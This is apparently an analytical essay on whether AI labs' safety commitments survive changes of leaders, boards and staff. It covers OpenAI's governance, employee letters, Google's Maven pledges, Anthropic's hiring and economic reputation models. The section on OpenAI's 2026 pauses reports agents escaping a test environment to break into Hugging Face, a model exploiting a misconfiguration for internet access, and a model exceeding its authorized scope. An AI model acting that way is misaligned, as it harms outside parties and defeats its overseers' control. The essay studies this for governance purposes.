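This promise to assist a rival requires nothing of OpenAI until the trigger arrives, and OpenAI decides whether it has arrived. OpenAI must judge that the rival is safe enough, close to success and ahead of OpenAI, so it never has to act if it always believes it is winning. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. On that forecast, AGI was well within the two-year window, but OpenAI would get there first and owe nobody any assistance.

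In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work but did not include the promise. He wrote that OpenAI would probably need to collaborate at times with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also committed to being open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but did not explain why he left out the promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that presented the five principles as the guide to its work.

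OpenAI's Charter, including its promise to step aside, was still on the company's website in September, so Euronews (2026) went further than the evidence in concluding that OpenAI would no longer do so. OpenAI probably came closest to joining forces with a rival on safety grounds during the merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become a conventional public benefit corporation alongside a separate nonprofit. Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit's planned role as philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI's nonprofit answered to Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. After "engagement and prompting" from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit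 in charge, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

Neither Altman nor the new board had kept the old arrangement voluntarily. It survived partly because the founders had made OpenAI a charity in 2015, which gave the two attorneys general the authority to question later changes. The founders' choice still constrained OpenAI after most of them had left, but outsiders had to enforce it.

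Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to the revised plan, on conditions. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main terms on control and safety are these:

- The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them.
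- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, or weaken the rights of the Class N shares.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board.
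- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the Foundation's board alone.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation is entitled to about a quarter of the company's value, but no other shareholder can appoint directors while it keeps its Class N shares. The Fletcher School therefore confused ownership with voting power when it wrote that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only a 26 percent stake. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen raised a more serious objection, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The old board tried to do so in November 2023 but failed, which partly supports his point.

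Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. He said that it had formally requested model delays twice and had caused others by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI gave up much because of these requests without knowing which models were delayed and for how long. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has staff of its own.

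### Which terms would bind a later board

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors could give up its control by deciding to relinquish the Class N shares. They could also approve a change to the company's mission or narrow the safety committee's authority. California must receive 21 days' written notice before the directors consent to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. It must also receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Notice gives the attorney general time to investigate or sue, but not the power to veto these changes.

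The directors also have a legal duty to the Foundation's mission. That duty might stop them from handing control to investors, but it would do less to prevent gradual neglect. A board could keep every share and committee in place, appoint members who rarely object, and still claim to serve the mission.

The memorandum is harder to undo because it ends only if both OpenAI and the California attorney general agree in writing. A San Francisco court hears any disputes. A new board would inherit the obligation even if its members disagreed with it. However, enforcement depends on the attorney general, an elected official who can also be replaced. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish its Charter, but it has no specific term on carrying out the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

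The people on the two boards matter as much as these terms. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published in October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. When the company needs the Foundation's approval, the people requesting it and the people granting it are therefore mostly the same.

David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain noted that both companies are prominent OpenAI customers. Altman had raised a similar objection to D'Angelo in 2023.

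The appointment of the other new director suggests the opposite. Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers whom the old board considered in 2023, joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026, but not the company's. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that he also joined the safety committee and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment came about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline and soon after OpenAI's worst safety failure.

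### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

OpenAI then paused or delayed its work several times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. Late that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because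 the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI under Altman can still put safety ahead of speed. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman and Brockman, in an essay on November 30, said the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. That is plausible for a company racing to train better models, though outsiders cannot measure it. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 70 percent in the third quarter. But that revenue came from models already on sale, so the effects of delayed training would appear later.

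If a lasting disposition explained the pauses, OpenAI should also have acted cautiously before the attack, but its record from May to July is poor. Researchers noticed agents communicating with one another as early as May. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. These details come from Not For Private Gain, which has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring but drew them largely from OpenAI's own disclosures.

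Altman led OpenAI throughout, and most directors were the same in early July as in late September, but by August the attack had happened and the public knew about it. A response to the breach therefore explains the timing better than a stable disposition of Altman or the board does. A weaker version of the disposition explanation is still possible, in which OpenAI's leaders cared about safety all along but underestimated the danger until July. Lower-level employees may also have decided to resume testing without consulting those leaders.

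The breach also makes the pauses less informative as signals. Another attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so even a company with no concern for safety would have had commercial reasons to pause.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat more revealing, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, apparently before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. But a cautious commercial company would have made the same decision about a defective product. Businesses now supply most of OpenAI's revenue and have good reason to refuse an agent that exceeds its instructions, and releasing one with a known fault would have given any later plaintiff strong evidence.

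Outside pressure does not easily explain the first pause, which began in August. Bonta opened his formal investigation of the attack in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI could have expected an investigation, though, because the memorandum already required regular meetings with his office. When OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both outside pressure and the memory of the breach influenced the decision, and their effects are hard to separate.

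The evidence since October is mixed. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had used teams of agents to attack its own defenses and had repaired the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI risks, had found further vulnerabilities in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In November OpenAI also began letting outside assessors, including METR, work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

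Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on November 16, the day OpenAI announced those assessments. He called the attack the predictable result of "an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, the disposition belongs to the firm as a whole and would outlast Altman, but no court has tested his claim. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had encountered the same problem and that it had published detailed reports on the attack.

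Brockman's political spending also complicates the case for a lasting disposition. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says they gave the money in a personal capacity, and The New York Times reported that they backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. A person can favor some safety rules and oppose others, but a donation of that size is a costlier signal than an essay.

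OpenAI still has the same chief executive, and he may soon face new shareholders. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company announced in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. In November, Brockman said it would go public when the time was right. Public shareholders would be unable to elect directors as long as the Foundation kept its Class N shares, but a falling share price would make each safety delay more visible and more expensive for employees paid in stock. A long safety delay after a listing, with no recent breach and no lawsuit pending, would be better evidence of a safety disposition than anything OpenAI did in 2026.

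## Staff letters, resignations and hiring

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the threat was enough to defeat the board. That dispute did not test their views on safety. But a similar threat can make a company more careful than its leaders would choose to be, and outsiders may then attribute the staff's safety disposition to the leaders.

Suppose a company has a risky project worth *V*. If it goes ahead, *n* employees will resign, and each will cost *r* to replace. Executives who care nothing about safety will still drop the project when *n* × *r* is greater than *V*, and they will look careful from outside. Their restraint lasts only while the inequality holds, and that can change under the same chief executive and board. The number *n* falls if employees change their minds or become afraid to object, *r* falls if equally good people are looking for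 work, and *V* rises if the market grows.

### Project Maven

News broke in March 2018 that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyze drone footage with AI, under a program called Project Maven. Fortune (2018) reported in April that Google insisted the work was "non-offensive", but that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the deal. The letter, reproduced in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, also asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". By May the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen employees had resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

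Google's executives began making concessions before any resignations were known. In April Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company was drafting ethical principles. Google later let the Maven contract expire, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). On June 7 Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which included four "Applications we will not pursue". *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) lists these as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. Data Center Dynamics noted that the ban on weapons covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people.

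The employees got less than they asked for. Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google* that Google did not cancel the contract at once and said it would still work with the military. A system that analyzes drone footage might not have counted as a weapon under the new wording.

Press reports at the time put the initial value of Google's Maven work at roughly $9 million to $15 million. If replacing a skilled engineer cost $500,000 (an invented figure), a dozen resignations would have cost Google $6 million, less than the contract was worth. But if executives expected one in a hundred of the 4,000 signers to follow, another 40 departures would have brought the total to $26 million. Google also hoped for larger defense contracts later, so it sacrificed more than Maven alone. Even so, fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people at Alphabet, Google's parent company, could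 plausibly make the project cost more than it was worth.

The timing points to the staff as the sender, since Google wrote the principles during the protest and in response to it. Circumstances don't explain the principles well, because Microsoft faced the same market and laws but announced in October 2018 that it would keep selling technology to the US military. But some of Google's leaders may have shared the protesters' objections. The founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had reportedly made a ban on military use of their technology a condition of the sale.

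### Why the pledges ended in 2025

Google removed all four exclusions on February 4, 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025).

Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder who by then led Google's AI work, explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president. According to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025), they wrote that the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved since 2018. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports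 national security" (Fortune, 2025).

Pichai was chief executive on both dates, so a change of chief executive does not explain the reversal. Other leaders did leave or step back, though. Greene left the cloud business in early 2019, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts at Alphabet that December but kept a majority of the votes. Hassabis's part in the reversal is harder to explain by turnover, because he defended removing a limit much like the one he had reportedly once demanded.

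The staff's leverage had weakened. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In August 2024, TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts and had received no meaningful response. Employees who objected to military work also had fewer other employers to choose from. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir.

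Those moves by rivals also made the pledges more expensive to keep, because defense agencies had become serious customers for AI. The 2025 reversal could therefore equally well mean that Google no longer feared its staff or that the contracts had become too valuable to refuse. The pledges did outlast the protest by more than six years and the first big layoffs by two. Putting them in writing apparently helped them last, if only because removing them was sure to attract criticism.

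Some employees still held similar views in 2026. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", in which hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signers wrote that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. If they were right, the staff of one company had little leverage alone, because a competitor would take any contract their company refused.

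### The founders who left OpenAI

Employees who lose an argument can also leave and pursue their views elsewhere. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Information, and they set up the new company in 2021. Contrary Research records that they included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy. InterCapital attributes the departure to differences over OpenAI's direction on AI safety. Dario Amodei gave a broader account in 2024, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue one's own.

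The conduct of both companies partly supports the idea that a safety disposition moved with the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Dario Amodei was then its research director and Jack Clark its policy director, and both later co-founded Anthropic. In 2022 Anthropic held back Claude, while OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board in advance.

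But OpenAI kept some of its caution after they left. It spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and a few months later it pledged computing power to the Superalignment team. The founders also had more control at Anthropic, where they no longer had to persuade OpenAI's other executives, so the same preferences would have had more effect there. An observer who had credited OpenAI with the restraint over GPT-2 should have moved some, but not all, of that credit to Anthropic in 2021.

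### Attraction, selection and attrition

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider offered a theory of how such differences between organizations grow. He argued that an organization's behavior depends mainly on the kind of people in it, and that three processes make those people more alike. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them (attraction), organizations hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider considered founders especially important because their goals determine whom the organization attracts first.

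The model predicts that a safety disposition at Anthropic can survive turnover. Founders who left a rival over safety would attract applicants with similar concerns and hire those who seem sincere, while colleagues who tire of the caution would leave. The disposition would then belong to the staff, and a new chief executive would inherit it. At OpenAI, the model predicts that each departure over safety makes the next more likely, because the remaining safety researchers have fewer allies and similar applicants go elsewhere. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and then joined Anthropic, which fits both predictions.

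Schneider and colleagues later tested the general idea on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that managers within an organization had more similar personalities than chance would produce. However, people with similar personalities can disagree about whether to delay a product.

Success also changes who applies. Joining Anthropic in 2021 meant betting on an unproven company, often by leaving a better-established one. Five years later, its employees' outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than the cost of exercising them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. An applicant who cares only about money now has good reason to apply and to profess concern about safety in the interview. Attrition also slows, because people who no longer fit will usually wait for their shares to vest.

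### How far growth dilutes the early staff

The Information counted roughly 300 Anthropic employees in December 2023 and about 3,000 in May 2026. Even if none of the 2023 employees had left, staff from the company's early years could make up at most about a tenth of the later total.

The true share of staff from 2023 is probably smaller. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Growth from 3,000 to 5,300 in four months is possible but would be remarkably fast, so the May figure may have been out of date. The staff of 2023 would make up at most 5.7 percent of the 5,300, or about 4 percent if a tenth of them had left each year. At least 82 percent of the employees in September 2026 had joined since the start of 2025.

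The staff's overall outlook therefore depends almost entirely on the people Anthropic hired later. Suppose that 90 percent of the 2023 staff would accept a serious loss of revenue for safety. If 70 percent of later hires felt the same, 71 percent of the whole staff would. If only 30 percent of later hires did, the overall figure would be 33 percent. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the 2023 staff can contribute no more than about six percentage points to the overall figure.

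The early employees have more influence than their share of headcount, because they include the founders and hold many of the senior posts. They also choose and train newcomers, which is how their outlook would persist under Schneider's model. Employees will also get some formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of employee shares that carry a vote on certain limited matters.

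Growth is changing the staff's leverage, and so is AI. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the company credits it with letting small teams do work that once took larger ones. A mass walkout by ordinary engineers might therefore do less damage than it would have in 2023. The few people who direct the AI systems may have become harder to replace, which would make their views count for more.

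### Exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

People who resign over safety could be the best witnesses to a company's disposition, but for years OpenAI gave them a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, declined to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

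Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is a far more informative signal than most resignations, because a person who only wanted a better job would have signed and kept the money. The agreements also make the silence of everyone who left OpenAI before May 2024 less informative, because someone who left over safety and signed would have looked the same in public as someone who left content.

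In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". AI for Less Suffering summarizes its four requests to AI companies:

- They should not use agreements that bar criticism over risks.
- They should set up a verifiably anonymous process for reporting concerns.
- They should allow employees to criticize risks to regulators and the public.
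- They should not retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter's thirteen signers were a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, but the small number is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they expected to be punished for speaking. The same fear would have kept others from signing.

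### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, signing a letter had become much safer. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. All 1,134 initial signers worked at companies building the most advanced AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter had 1,324 signers when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. The copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the initial signers, 267 were anonymous.

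The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that a company acting alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, so the laboratories wanted rules that bound them all.

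Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed the petition. So did Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI work. Anthropic said it supported the petition. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

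An employee at Anthropic or OpenAI risked little by signing, because executives signed too and both companies responded warmly. The Maven protesters had asked their own employer to give up a contract, and some resigned when it did not act. The 2026 signers asked their employers for nothing and did not threaten to leave. Their signatures are good evidence that many employees worry about the pace of AI research, but weak evidence that they would accept a loss to slow it down.

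Comments from 70 signers show how much people who signed the same wording could disagree. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option to slow down. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, also of Anthropic, wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does".

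Anthropic's leaders seem to take the same view as Reynolds-Haertle. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the company's filing that it would not pace the frontier on its own. A chief executive and hundreds of employees can therefore want a slowdown while the company continues at full speed. For now, a new chief executive who did not want one would behave in much the same way.

### Who signs and who leaves

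thezvi quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who compared each company's signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. Schneider's model would predict that order, with the most support at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety.

The gap could equally come from differences in willingness to sign. For example, 60 percent of the staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI might have agreed with the letter. Trask's figures would then follow if about 16 percent of those who agreed signed at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, and about 5.5 percent did at OpenAI. Those who did not sign include opponents, people who never saw the letter and people who agreed but avoid petitions. Thezvi noted that the organizers seemed to have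 concentrated on senior staff, so the list is better evidence about influential employees than about typical ones.

People who resign over safety are even less representative. They are more worried than those who stay, and the ones who speak publicly are probably more worried still, or better able to bear the consequences. Counting them therefore exaggerates the concern inside the company. Each departure also removes a worried person from the staff, so a company can have many such resignations while its remaining staff become steadily less worried on average.

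A confidential survey of a random sample of employees would avoid most of these problems, but no AI company or outside researcher appears to have published one. The nearest substitutes cover other groups. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent questions to 92 experts at AI laboratories, universities and civil society organizations, and 51 replied. Nearly all of them agreed that laboratories should assess a model's risks before releasing it. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents could agree with a practice without giving anything up. The researchers did not ask whether laboratory employees would resign if their employer abandoned the practice, which executives would need to know to judge the risk of abandoning it.

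## Reputation models in which the decision-maker can be replaced

Chief executives, directors and employees eventually leave, but customers go on trusting or distrusting a company by its name. Game theorists have worked out when this makes sense, using models of firms that sell ordinary goods and services whose quality customers cannot judge before buying. The same reasoning applies to safety, which is at least as hard for outsiders to judge.

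*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) explains that a reputation can be a belief about a hidden trait, such as a consultant's skill, or about hidden conduct, such as how hard the consultant will work. In the second case, customers rely on the consultant's incentives. The difference matters when a company changes leaders. Customers who trusted the company because its chief executive was careful should trust it less once that person may have gone, but they have no such reason to change their minds if they trusted it because care was profitable for whoever ran it.

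### Kreps: a good name as property

In the standard theory of repeated dealings, sellers stay honest because cheating today would lose them future business, so the theory requires a seller who will still be around later. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, showed how a firm could take the place of this long-lived seller. Each seller works for a short period, but the firm's name lasts. According to the online study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010), a seller buys the name and can sell it for the same price at the end of the period, unless the seller has abused customers' trust, which makes the name worthless.

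Suppose an owner earns *h* by honoring customers' trust and a larger amount *a* by abusing it. An honest owner ends the period with *h* plus the resale price *P* of the firm's name, while a dishonest one has only *a*, so honesty pays if *h* + *P* is greater than *a*. If buyers compete for the name, the price settles where the yearly profit equals the interest on the purchase, so *P* = *h*/*i*, where *i* is the interest rate. With a profit of 10 and interest of 10 percent (invented figures), the name is worth 100, and an owner will cheat only for a gain of more than 110.

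None of these owners has to care about customers. Observers would learn nothing about a founder's character from a safety signal in this model, but they could expect the conduct to outlast the founder, because each new owner would have the same reason to protect the name. Chief executives do not buy their companies' names, but many hold shares whose price depends partly on the company's reputation. An executive who must keep the shares for some years after leaving is in roughly the same position as Kreps's seller.

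The arrangement breaks down if a single opportunity to cheat is worth more than the name, or if everyone knows who the last owner will be. The last owner cannot resell the name and so will cheat. Nobody will therefore pay the second-to-last owner for it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner. An AI executive who expects the company's next system to decide the competition is in much the same position as a last owner, because the company's good name may be worth little afterwards.

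Customers must also be able to recognize abuse. Kreps wrote that a full theory of corporate culture would need a framework for dealing with the unforeseen, which economists then lacked. Many safety decisions concern situations nobody foresaw when the company made its promises, so managers and customers may disagree about whether it has broken them. A promise not to release a model that fails a named test is easier for a successor to keep, and for outsiders to check, than a promise to act responsibly.

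Even under these conditions, trust is only one possible outcome. If customers expect every owner to cheat, the name has no resale value and every owner does cheat. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) make the general point in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that, in models of this kind, past behavior predicts future behavior in some equilibria (sets of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own) but not in others. Kreps's model therefore explains how a safety reputation could survive a change of leader, but it gives no reason to think that any particular company's reputation will.

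### Tadelis: names that change hands unseen

In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. Some owners are good at the work and others are bad, and customers cannot see when ownership changes. He found that people will always trade names under these conditions, even if everyone knows when the economy will end. He also proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names.

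Bad owners buy some of the good names, and customers have to allow for this. If only good owners bought them, customers would pay the full price for anything sold under a good name. A bad owner who bought one could then collect that price until enough failures had accumulated, and would value the name highly, having little hope of building a good record from nothing. A good owner can build a record without buying a name and may not be willing to pay as much for one.

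Allowing for a possible sale lowers customers' trust even in firms that have never changed hands. Suppose customers are 90 percent sure that the original owner of a well-regarded firm is good. If there is a 20 percent chance that the firm has been sold, and half of all buyers are good, their confidence in the firm should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 percent. A good original owner who never sold therefore loses eight percentage points of trust because other owners might have sold.

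Tadelis's assumption of hidden sales fits chief executives poorly, since the press reports their departures within hours. It fits the people below them much better, because outsiders rarely know who decides how much computing power a safety team receives, or whether the person who argued for an earlier delay still attends the meetings. When outsiders cannot see who makes decisions inside a company, they should give its safety signal less weight from the start, and even less as time passes.

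Economists disagree about whether a market in business names improves conduct. One argument is that an owner close to retirement will keep up standards in order to sell the name for more. Consistent with this, Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. In a related model, Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that the trade lowers what a reputation earns them while they work. In Filipovich's (2000) models, trade in names never improves the results of trade between buyers and sellers and can make them worse.

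### Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson: reputations that fade without turnover

A reputation can also wear out while the same person stays in charge. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson studied one long-lived firm that deals with a new customer in each period. The payoffs below come from their leading example, with labels adapted to safety. The firm's payoff comes first in each pair.

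| | Customer relies on the firm | Customer takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm gains 1 by cutting corners, whatever the customer does. So in a single encounter the firm will cut corners, the customer will take precautions, and each will get 1. Both would be better off if the firm took care and the customer relied on it. Customers will rely on the firm only if they think it is more likely than not to take care.

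Customers initially think the firm may be one of two types. A committed firm always takes care, whatever the payoffs, while an ordinary firm maximizes its own long-run payoff. Customers never see the firm's action, only a public result that is more often good when the firm has taken care. An ordinary firm can take care for a while so that customers will think it is committed, and a sufficiently patient one can earn almost 2 per period on average by building this reputation.

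Cripps and his co-authors proved that this reputation cannot last if the firm is in fact ordinary, because the probability that customers assign to its being committed falls to zero in the long run. Their theorem requires that every result be possible after every action, so that no single result proves how the firm acted, and that customers with enough data could infer the firm's behavior from the frequency of good results. It also requires that customers have one best response to the committed firm's conduct, and that an ordinary firm would not choose that conduct in a single encounter.

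The proof works by contradiction. Suppose customers never stopped thinking that an ordinary firm might be committed. With unlimited data, they could remain unsure only if ordinary and committed firms behaved alike, so they would expect both to take care. They would then rely on the firm whatever its latest result. But an ordinary firm that knew this would cut corners, and the two types would no longer behave alike.

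A firm that customers already trust can fail to take care once with almost no damage to its reputation. Suppose a bad result follows 20 percent of the time when a firm takes care and 80 percent of the time when it does not, and customers expect a committed firm to take care and an ordinary firm not to. If they are 99.99 percent sure that the firm is committed, one bad result lowers their confidence only to 99.96 percent. After many such lapses, however, customers learn that the firm is not committed.

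The theorem applies to leaders who only imitate careful ones. A leader who would take care no matter the sacrifice does not have this reason to slip, so the result gives outsiders no reason to doubt such a leader. It does imply that a costly signal sent early, while the company was still building its reputation, is weak evidence of what the same leaders will do once customers and regulators have stopped checking closely. The theorem does not specify when the collapse will occur, and it could take decades.

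If customers could see each action directly, one lapse would expose an imitator, and Cripps and colleagues note that a permanent reputation is then possible. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company, as OpenAI began to allow in November 2026, bring it somewhat closer to that level of monitoring, because they see more of the company's testing than customers do, though far from all of it.

### Mailath and Samuelson: why possible replacement keeps a firm working

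Cripps and his co-authors concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs a source of fresh uncertainty about types. Two of them, Mailath and Samuelson, had already studied one in *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (1998), where the key ingredient is the continual possibility that a worse firm will replace a competent one. They developed the idea in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2000), which appeared in a journal in 2001.

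In their model, a competent firm can choose high effort at a cost, but an inept firm can make only a low effort. Customers see noisy evidence of quality and pay more when they think the firm is more likely to be competent. Owners occasionally leave, and competent and inept newcomers compete to take over the firm's name. A competent firm works hard to show that it is not inept.

The possibility of replacement restores the incentive that was missing at 99.99 percent confidence, because the firm can never become so trusted that a lapse doesn't hurt its reputation. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance each year of a new owner, and 30 percent of new owners are competent. Customers who were certain last year that the firm was competent can now be at most 89.5 percent sure (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3). With the same frequencies of bad results as before, one bad result lowers their confidence to about 68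 percent.

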